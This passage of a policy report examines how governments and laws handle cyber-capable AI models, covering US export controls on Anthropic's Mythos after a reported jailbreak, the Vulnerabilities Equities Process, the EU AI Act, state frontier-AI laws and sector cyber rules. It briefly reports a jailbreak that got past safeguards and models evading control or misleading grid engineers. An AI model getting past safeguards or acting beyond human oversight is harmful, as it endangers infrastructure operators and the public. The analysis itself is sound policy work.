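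If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran them itself, and the government has published no technical evidence to check them against. Officials may have worried less about this one exploit than about what the same method might produce next. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking skills, though it expected somebody eventually would.

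#### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored access for approved American organisations that defend networks or provide infrastructure. For the next few days, the government effectively decided which operators could use the model.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said his department based the decision on its evaluation of the remaining risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company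 also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that such episodes have turned the voluntary order into a licensing system in practice. Kessler gave this view some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. But all the main American developers had testing agreements with CAISI before 12 June, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's dated back to 2024, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of their cooperation. That fear better explains why OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 on the same day that Anthropic regained part of its access.

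### The government against the five tests

The US government has a much stronger claim than a company to authority over AI models, because voters chose the President and Congress passed the export law. But it is doubtful that the law covers a chatbot. The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that no government had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

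Restricting access to Claude under the export rules is legally difficult because users receive only its answers, not the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can train a copy on enough of the answers, a technique called distillation. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes a program's machine code, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers count as controlled technology because they help build cyber weapons, but the letter restricted whole models rather than particular answers.

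Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, and the essay calls it novel and uncertain. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law clearly covered it. Even if the law had been clear, a Kenyan phone company that lost access to Fable would have had no say in the decision.

**Competence.** The NSA and CAISI can probably judge a model's hacking skills as well as anyone outside the labs. The June letter is less impressive. Kessler said it did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an export licence normally involves, so the Energy Department, which knows the power grid, had no guaranteed say. A ban on foreign employees could also have kept away some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, a point Rozenshtein makes about a narrower version of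 the control.

The technical basis is also puzzling. When asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler named CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if Commerce considered even a small remaining risk unacceptable, but nobody in government has given that explanation.

**Even-handedness.** The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable skills. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in *The Register* that officials who help choose trusted partners could use that power against companies they are in conflict with.

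OpenAI had no such feud and still had to delay its launch by about two weeks, which suggests that the action against Anthropic was not simply a vendetta. But the government sent OpenAI a request before release and Anthropic an order after release. If Sacks is right that Anthropic also received a request and refused it, the government treated the two companies more alike than it seems. Neither side has published anything that would settle whether he is right.

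The government did worst at publishing its reasons. The Cato Institute objected that the public learned of the June order from Anthropic rather than the administration. The government could have said what kind of danger it saw and what would end the restriction, even if it needed to hide how it learned about a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so under a statute and through a transparent, fair process. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived.

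Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court and no appeal process for a developer whose model gets the label or an operator that fails to become a trusted partner. Courts can still review the export letter, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution. A small company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

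Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person. A rural electric cooperative cannot expect such a meeting and would need a quick, cheap way to appeal, which the government does not offer.

### A government that also wants the flaws

A deeper objection to giving governments control of these models is that governments have a conflict of interest over software flaws. An intelligence service can use an unpatched flaw to break into a foreign ministry's computers, and a military can use one to disable an enemy's radar, but only until the vendor fixes it. The same government is supposed to protect hospitals at home that run the same software, which gives it a reason to tell the vendor. The hospitals have no way of knowing whether the government reported the flaw or kept it secret.

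Exploits that governments keep secret can leak and be used in attacks. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks criminals or spies had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, according to the UK's National Audit Office. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so slow patching was partly to blame, but vendors and hospitals would have had much longer to fix the flaw if the agency had reported it when it first found it.

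#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which software flaws to keep secret. The White House published its current charter in November 2017. "Equities" means the competing interests that agencies have in a flaw.

When an agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known, it submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and any with an interest has about five working days to say so and to recommend either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. If the agencies disagree, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies discusses the case and can decide by majority vote. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, as well as Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. After a decision to disclose, the government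 aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the case every year.

The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or military operations. The charter presumes that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. But agreements with foreign governments or private companies can keep a flaw out of the process, and a misconfigured system does not count as a flaw. An unclassified report for 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed, 39, but not the number it kept secret.

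Cyber-capable models make this procedure harder to run and weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. A board that debates flaws one at a time could not keep up if agencies started finding them at anything like the rate of Glasswing's partners. Keeping a flaw secret also makes sense only if rivals are unlikely to find it, and they are much more likely to find it when several companies' models can search the same code and open-weight models follow months later. The board should therefore disclose more often than it did in 2017, but outsiders have no figures showing whether it does.

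#### The NSA and Mythos

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models, and the government may have a model for a month before other partners do. The NSA, which also runs the secretariat for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, could spend that month searching Cisco's products for flaws before Cisco has access to the model. The order doesn't mention that process. It does allow conditions on how the government uses a model, so a developer could insist that officials only test it. But the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done so.

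Very little is publicly known about how the NSA uses Mythos. The *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use the model, according to *Small Wars Journal*'s *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The phrase "Cyber Ops" in *Small Wars Journal*'s headline for the story could mean defending American networks, attacking foreign ones or both. The report does not show that the agency has kept secret any flaw that Mythos found.

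#### Three replies

Defenders of government control can first reply that voters can replace officials who they think care more about spying than about hospitals, but cannot vote out Anthropic's board. This argument works for policies that voters can see, but it is weak when officials secretly decide not to disclose a flaw in a heart monitor, because voters will probably hear of the flaw only if somebody steals an exploit for it, as happened with EternalBlue.

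Courts and legislatures can examine some of what the government keeps secret. Judges can read classified evidence in private, and Democratic members of Congress questioned Kessler about the June letter. Anthropic has also taken the Pentagon to court over the supply-chain label. But courts can act only when someone brings a case, and a water utility cannot sue over a flaw it doesn't know about.

The best reply is that governments know things companies don't. An agency that reads a hostile intelligence service's messages may learn that the service is studying one brand of pump controller. The maker of that brand should then get the model before a larger firm that faces no particular threat. Anthropic could not learn this by testing the model. A developer should therefore listen to the NSA about who needs help first, but the agency could give that advice without setting the threshold or having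 the model to itself for a month.

Britain has a similar conflict of interest. Its NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has its own process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret. But AISI, which tests the models, belongs to a civilian ministry and publishes many of its results. The United States already has a civilian tester in CAISI, and the White House could move the decision on the threshold there without asking Congress. The NSA would still supply intelligence, and a hospital would have less reason to suspect that the officials judging a model's dangerous capabilities also hoped to use them.

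## What the law requires of AI developers

Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to cooperate, but some legislatures have imposed duties on them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws in 2025 and 2026. An electricity company would want to know whether these laws let anyone stop the release of a dangerous model, who decides which defenders get it, and whom the developer has to tell if the model causes a blackout.

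### European duties on the most capable models

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for models on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Harm to public health, safety or security counts. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model, for instance after an alert from a scientific panel. A model trained with fewer calculations could therefore still qualify if it were unusually good at hacking.

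Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks at EU level, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires them to keep documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office and to share some of it with companies that build the models into their products. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk, so a Chinese company that offers a powerful open-weight model in Europe has the same duties as Anthropic.

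The duty to mitigate applies most directly to the release of a model. A developer that gave everyone in Europe an unfiltered Mythos would probably breach it. But as Just Security points out, neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Anthropic could cite its restricted access, and OpenAI could cite its filters. A third developer could cite weaker filters, and the Commission would have to show why they were inadequate.

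The Act also covers only models on the EU market and exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A restricted release to a few European customers probably counts, because the Act's definition of making a model available includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business. Some internal use also counts, such as use in processes that are essential to a service for others, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But a developer that kept a model out of Europe entirely might have no obligations to the Commission, even if someone elsewhere used the model to attack a European grid.

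### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes any of several harms. These include death, serious harm to a person's health and "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

The word "irreversible" makes the standard hard to meet. Destroying a transformer that takes a year to replace plausibly qualifies as irreversible disruption. But if an attack opens breakers across a region and engineers restore power the next morning, the developer could argue that the disruption doesn't qualify, unless somebody died or suffered serious harm in the meantime.

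It is also unclear how the definition applies to a model that helps an attacker. A model that writes a working exploit on request has not malfunctioned, though it may have indirectly led to the damage. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds that the Act contradicts itself on whether the rules concern AI systems (finished applications) or the models inside them. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help because, according to Freshfields, it covers only high-risk systems, not the separate duty on model developers.

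The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a reasonable suspicion that their model was involved in one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But developers can only report incidents they know about. A water utility under attack seldom knows which model wrote the exploit, and if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no record of it.

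### Whether the Commission can enforce the Act in time

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

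These powers are the best argument that Europe has already solved much of the problem. An elected parliament and national governments approved them, so they meet the test of authorisation for Europeans. They apply to careless developers as well as careful ones. Even the vagueness of the duty to mitigate is defensible, because nobody writing the Act in 2024 could have specified the right safeguards for Mythos, and the Commission can ask for more as better safeguards appear.

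One objection is that enforcers may lack the access or speed to use their powers. ENISA, for example, waited five months for Mythos and then got an older version. But this is limited evidence for the objection, because most of the wait came before the Commission's powers began, and ENISA had no legal right to the model, whereas the AI Office can now demand access.

Anthropic told the EU in the spring that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos. If the US government forbade sharing a model, as it did in June, the developer would have to either accept a European fine or break US export law. Evaluations also take time, and open-weight models catch up in the meantime.

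Even a fast and well-informed Commission would have a limited remedy. If it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from Europe, European hospitals would lose a way to find flaws in their own systems, while attackers outside Europe could keep using the model or its imitators. The power to order a withdrawal is useful against a developer that releases a model recklessly, but it does not help a European operator that cannot get the model.

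### AI that keeps infrastructure safe

The Act has a separate category of high-risk AI systems, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A typical example is a system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main. Its provider will have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

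A component meant only for cybersecurity does not count as high-risk. A utility that used Claude only to look for flaws in its software would therefore not be using a high-risk system, which spares defenders a good deal of paperwork when they need to move quickly. But the exclusion also covers security tools that can disrupt operations. If a tool automatically disconnects a pump controller when it detects an intruder, a false alarm would stop the pump, yet the tool would still be excluded because its purpose is only cybersecurity.

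The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, narrowed the category further. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance do not have one. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude AI that is merely supportive or informational, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

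Thapa and colleagues describe an assistant that advises a grid engineer on switching after an attacker has tampered with its manuals. The amended definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers components whose failure endangers people or property, as well as those with a safety function. Bad switching advice can create that danger, so a regulator would have a reasonable case for including the assistant, even though a vendor that sells it as a reference tool can argue that it has no safety function. These duties apply only from 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. Until then, operators are installing such systems without the protection the Act was supposed to provide.

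### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of it and take effect on 1 January 2027, although the main duties in Illinois begin a year later. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties, and all the penalties for breaking them, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a model that is very good at hacking could stay below both thresholds.

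A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. It must follow that framework or face a penalty. This makes company promises enforceable, which is an advance on the voluntary commitments of 2023. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California could penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework to keep models with strong cyber capabilities from the general public, but not for replacing that promise with a weaker one.

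None of these laws lets a state block a model because it is too dangerous. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does forbid large developers from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so it is more like a business registration than a safety review.

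#### The narrow definition of catastrophe

The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

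If a military hacker directs a model step by step into a power grid, the condition about oversight seems to put the attack outside the definition, however many people die. An attack in which a person sets the goal and leaves the model to work alone for hours is harder to classify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess risks from the NSA's lawful use of its model.

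The incident reporting rules are just as narrow. Suppose a model working by itself poisons a town's water and makes 40 people seriously ill. That is below the threshold of 50, so the developer would have to report it only if it met another condition, such as a loss of control over the model that injured someone. Unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos in April, but its developer would have to report that only if they reached the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and someone died or was injured as a result. In Europe, serious harm to one person's health could be enough to require a report.

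California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe the incident happened. All three states require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They don't require the developer to tell the utility or hospital concerned. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, so an operator might never learn that a report described its network.

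The largest penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York's legislature first chose $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also uses the reduced figures. A penalty of this size would hurt the developer with a turnover of €20 billion mainly through bad publicity.

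#### Annual audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details here come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

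An auditor would check a developer against the developer's own framework. It could discover, for example, that the developer had promised background checks on users of its cyber models and that nobody had done them. If the framework favored large software firms over rural hospitals, the auditor could confirm that staff had applied the preference consistently, but the law would not require the auditor to assess whether the preference was fair.

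The main provisions compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties on models August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
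| Incident reports | Without undue delay; two days for infrastructure under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
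| Power to stop a dangerous release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None | None |
| Rules on which defenders get access | None | None | None | None |

### Congress

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on AI developers. General laws apply to them, including the export law the Commerce Department used in June, but Congress did not write that law to make developers assess their models or report accidents. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 would have been a start, but by April it had repeatedly stalled in committee. Just Security attributed this to partisanship, a dispute over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing to China. The remote-access bill the House passed in January would only tighten export controls.

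For now, the three state laws are similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Congress could quickly override them. The Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework asked it to override state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so. If Congress overrode the states without adopting duties of its own, American operators would have only the executive branch's voluntary arrangements and whatever protection they got from Europe's rules.

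### The choice between defenders

None of these laws specifies which defenders should get a restricted model. The closest rule, which all three states have, requires a developer deploying a new model to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its uses. Giving Mythos to Cisco to scan Cisco's code would count as deployment, because the laws exempt sharing only when its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer would therefore have to disclose that it restricted cyber work, but not how it chose Cisco, or how many water utilities it turned down and why.

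Under the EU AI Act, a developer can present restricted access to a model as one of its measures against systemic risk. The Commission can object if the developer gives access to too many dangerous users, but the Act doesn't let it object if the developer excludes too many hospitals. Article 89 lets companies that build a model into their own products complain to the AI Office about breaches of the Act. A hospital that was refused access can't use this process, because it has no such product and the refusal doesn't breach the Act.

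## What the law requires of power, water, health and communications operators

Hospitals have few rights against AI developers, but they have legal duties, as do power companies, water utilities and telephone carriers. These duties apply no matter who attacks an operator or with what tools, but they are stricter in some sectors than in others. In the United States, a power company can be fined more than a million dollars a day for poor cyber security, while a small water utility has almost no specific federal duties.

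### Power

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards for the grid compulsory. The law covers "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", as quoted in National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). That system includes the larger power stations and the high-voltage lines, but not the local wires that run down a street.

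A private non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them:

1. FERC, a utility or anyone else asks NERC for a new standard, and NERC appoints a drafting team, mostly from the industry.
2. The team publishes a draft and takes comments. Registered voters, most of them from utilities, then vote on it, and it needs a weighted two-thirds majority.
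3. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
4. FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC cannot rewrite a standard, but it can order NERC to address a problem by a set date.

Six regional bodies, supervised by NERC, then audit the companies, and FERC leads some audits itself. Penalties depend on how serious a risk the violation created, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Most penalties are far smaller, though in 2019 a utility that NERC did not name agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

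The cyber rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, require the operator of most of the Texas grid to secure its critical computer systems, report security incidents and keep recovery plans (ERCOT, 2026). The standards sort systems into high, medium and low impact, and require much less of the lowest group. In March, FERC (2026) approved a stricter standard for that group, CIP-003-11, which requires password protections for remote users and intruder detection, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

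These precautions are basic, yet they are only being added in 2026, and operators usually get years to comply. FERC approved an earlier version of the same standard in March 2023, and it took effect on 1 April 2026, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that several generations of them can appear in the time a single CIP standard takes to come into force.

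NERC can move faster when FERC insists. Large data centres can change their demand for electricity almost instantly, which can destabilise the grid. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file standards for such "computational loads", and rules for registering their owners, by 31 December, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the order made NERC's existing voluntary timetable binding. By mid-October, three months after the order, the standards had passed their final industry ballot and were waiting for approval from NERC's board and FERC, as Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. However, NERC had been studying the problem since August 2024, so the whole process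 took much longer than three months.

NERC can also issue alerts, which are quicker but weaker. In May it told companies to take seven "Essential Actions" on computational loads and answer 33 questions. They had to acknowledge the alert and reply, but they face no penalty for skipping the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

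No CIP standard specifically covers AI, so auditors apply the existing ones. FERC's staff reported in October 2026 that tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot were increasingly present inside the networks that the standards protect. Companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The staff assessed the tools under CIP-004-7, which governs who may access grid systems and sensitive information about them.

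That standard works best if a tool changes little after a company approves it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that vendors add features to AI tools already in use and change the model behind an unchanged product name. The consultancy's *AI Change Management for Utilities* adds that such an update can alter how a tool behaves without changing the baseline configuration that a company must record. A grid engineer could therefore get different advice from the same assistant from one day to the next, while the company's records remained correct and complete.

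States regulate the local networks that the federal standards leave out. New York regulators audited how utilities use AI and warned that growing dependence on it creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

### Water

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water but has no power like FERC's to approve detailed cyber standards. Under a 2018 law, a community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its electronic controls, and write an emergency plan. Every five years it must certify to the EPA that it has done both, but the EPA does not receive the assessment itself. The law also sets no minimum level of protection, so a utility could record that a pump controller still has its factory password and leave it unchanged without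 breaking this law.

About four in five community water systems are too small for the law to cover. The smallest systems it covers had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June 2026, less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, and their next ones are due in 2031. The EPA can issue emergency orders when a threat to drinking water is imminent, but by then an attacker may already have access to a system's controls.

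In March 2023 the EPA tried to use its existing powers to strengthen the cyber security of water systems. State inspectors already visit these systems regularly to check their equipment and operation. The agency issued a memorandum that interpreted "equipment" and "operation" to include the cyber security of control systems, so inspectors would have to examine it and states would have to make utilities correct serious weaknesses. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two associations of water utilities, arguing that the EPA had created a new duty without the public consultation the law requires. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

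One of those associations, the American Water Works Association, supports a different plan, modelled on NERC. Under a bill reintroduced in the House in 2025, a new Water Risk and Resilience Organization would draft cyber standards with the industry's help, and the EPA would approve and help enforce them. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that year. The association had objected to the EPA's method and said that inspectors lacked the expertise, so its support for the bill is consistent. The bill would also give utilities far more say over their own rules. It covers systems that serve at least 3,300 people, so it would leave out most small utilities.

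### Health

American hospitals must follow the Security Rule, which the health department issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule protects electronic patient records, including their availability when a doctor needs them. It also binds insurers and "business associates", the companies that handle patient records for hospitals and insurers. The department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and breaches and can fine any of these organizations. Many of the rule's technical measures are "addressable", which means a hospital may use an alternative, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable.

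In January 2025 the department proposed to remove most of that flexibility. Hospitals would have to encrypt records, use multi-factor logins, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and hire or assign someone to try to break into their systems every year. They would have to install patches for critical flaws within 15 days and for high-risk ones within 30, with exceptions where no patch exists or the patch would do harm. Hospitals would also list AI tools that handle patient records and include them in their risk assessments.

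The department estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Hospital associations asked the Trump administration to drop it, and the department had not finalized it by the end of 2025. The proposed 15-day deadline was ambitious for hospitals at the time, but even that may be too long given the NCSC's later advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

A separate law binds medical device manufacturers. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for a new internet-capable device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, a list of the device's software components, and evidence that they can supply patches. This is the clearest American example of a rule that puts the duty on the party able to repair the product. But it does not generally apply to devices approved earlier, and hospitals keep infusion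 pumps and scanners for many years.

### Communications

In late 2024 the US government disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. By December it had counted at least nine breached companies. The hackers obtained call records and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. China denies involvement.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded in January 2025 with a ruling on a 1994 wiretapping law that requires carriers to ensure any interception on their premises has legal authority. The FCC interpreted this as a duty to secure their whole networks against unlawful access, and the ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed that carriers certify a cyber security plan each year.

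In November 2025, after its majority had changed, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority said that the FCC had misread the 1994 law and that carriers had since agreed to strengthen their networks voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that the FCC was abandoning its only meaningful response to the intrusions and relying on promises it could not enforce.

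The legal criticism is reasonable, since an old wiretap rule is a weak basis for governing an entire network. But the FCC did not replace the ruling with a general duty. It still bans certain Chinese equipment and requires carriers to report major outages and breaches of customer data. None of these rules covers whether a carrier tests its network with AI or how quickly it acts on what the AI finds.

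### Europe, Britain and Australia

Other governments regulate the sectors together and hold operators more responsible for their suppliers. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers 18 sectors, including the four described here. Operators must manage cyber risk, consider each direct supplier's weaknesses, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. Managers can be personally liable, and the largest operators face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 also directly regulates some suppliers, such as cloud companies and firms that manage other organisations' computers. Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 for not fully doing so.

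The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update a 2018 regulation. As introduced, the bill would extend the regulation to data centres and firms that manage computers for others. It would also let a regulator designate any supplier as critical if a failure there could seriously disrupt an essential service. The regulator could then impose duties directly on the supplier, without relying on the operator's contract.

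Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors. Operators must register their assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a programme for managing risks from hackers, suppliers, staff and physical hazards (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026). As a last resort in a serious incident, the government can order an operator to act or can have its own cyber agency step in.

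### Whether these rules reach an AI developer

All these laws apply to operators, and some also cover their suppliers. An AI developer can fall under them if it is an operator or a supplier.

| What the developer does | Rule that can apply | What the rule controls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a large data centre connected to the high-voltage grid | NERC's proposed standards, for sites of 50 megawatts or more | The data centre's effect on the grid |
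| Sells an assistant that a power company uses on a protected network | CIP standards, through the power company | The assistant's access, and how the company buys software |
| Handles patient records for an American hospital | HIPAA Security Rule, directly | The security of those records |
| Provides a service that a British operator depends on | The UK bill, if a regulator designates the developer | The security of that service |
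| Refuses an operator a model that could find its flaws | None | |
| Makes a model that an attacker turns on an operator | None | |

A regulator can set rules for an AI company's data centres without regulating its models. Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, lists AI facilities among the sites the standards would cover. NERC would treat them as electricity users whose demand might drop suddenly. If a developer rents computing from another company, NERC might not register the developer. NERC had issued only voluntary guidance on protecting data centres from hackers. In *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers this too slow a response to models like Mythos.

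Contracts with suppliers do not fill the gap either. A CIP standard requires power companies to plan for the risks of buying from vendors, including how a vendor will tell them about flaws in its products. It does not require them to reopen existing contracts, and NERC cannot punish a vendor that breaks its promise. FERC's staff have told power companies to check the outside firms they rely on, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). But a power company has nothing to check if it has no contract with the developer of the model an attacker is using.

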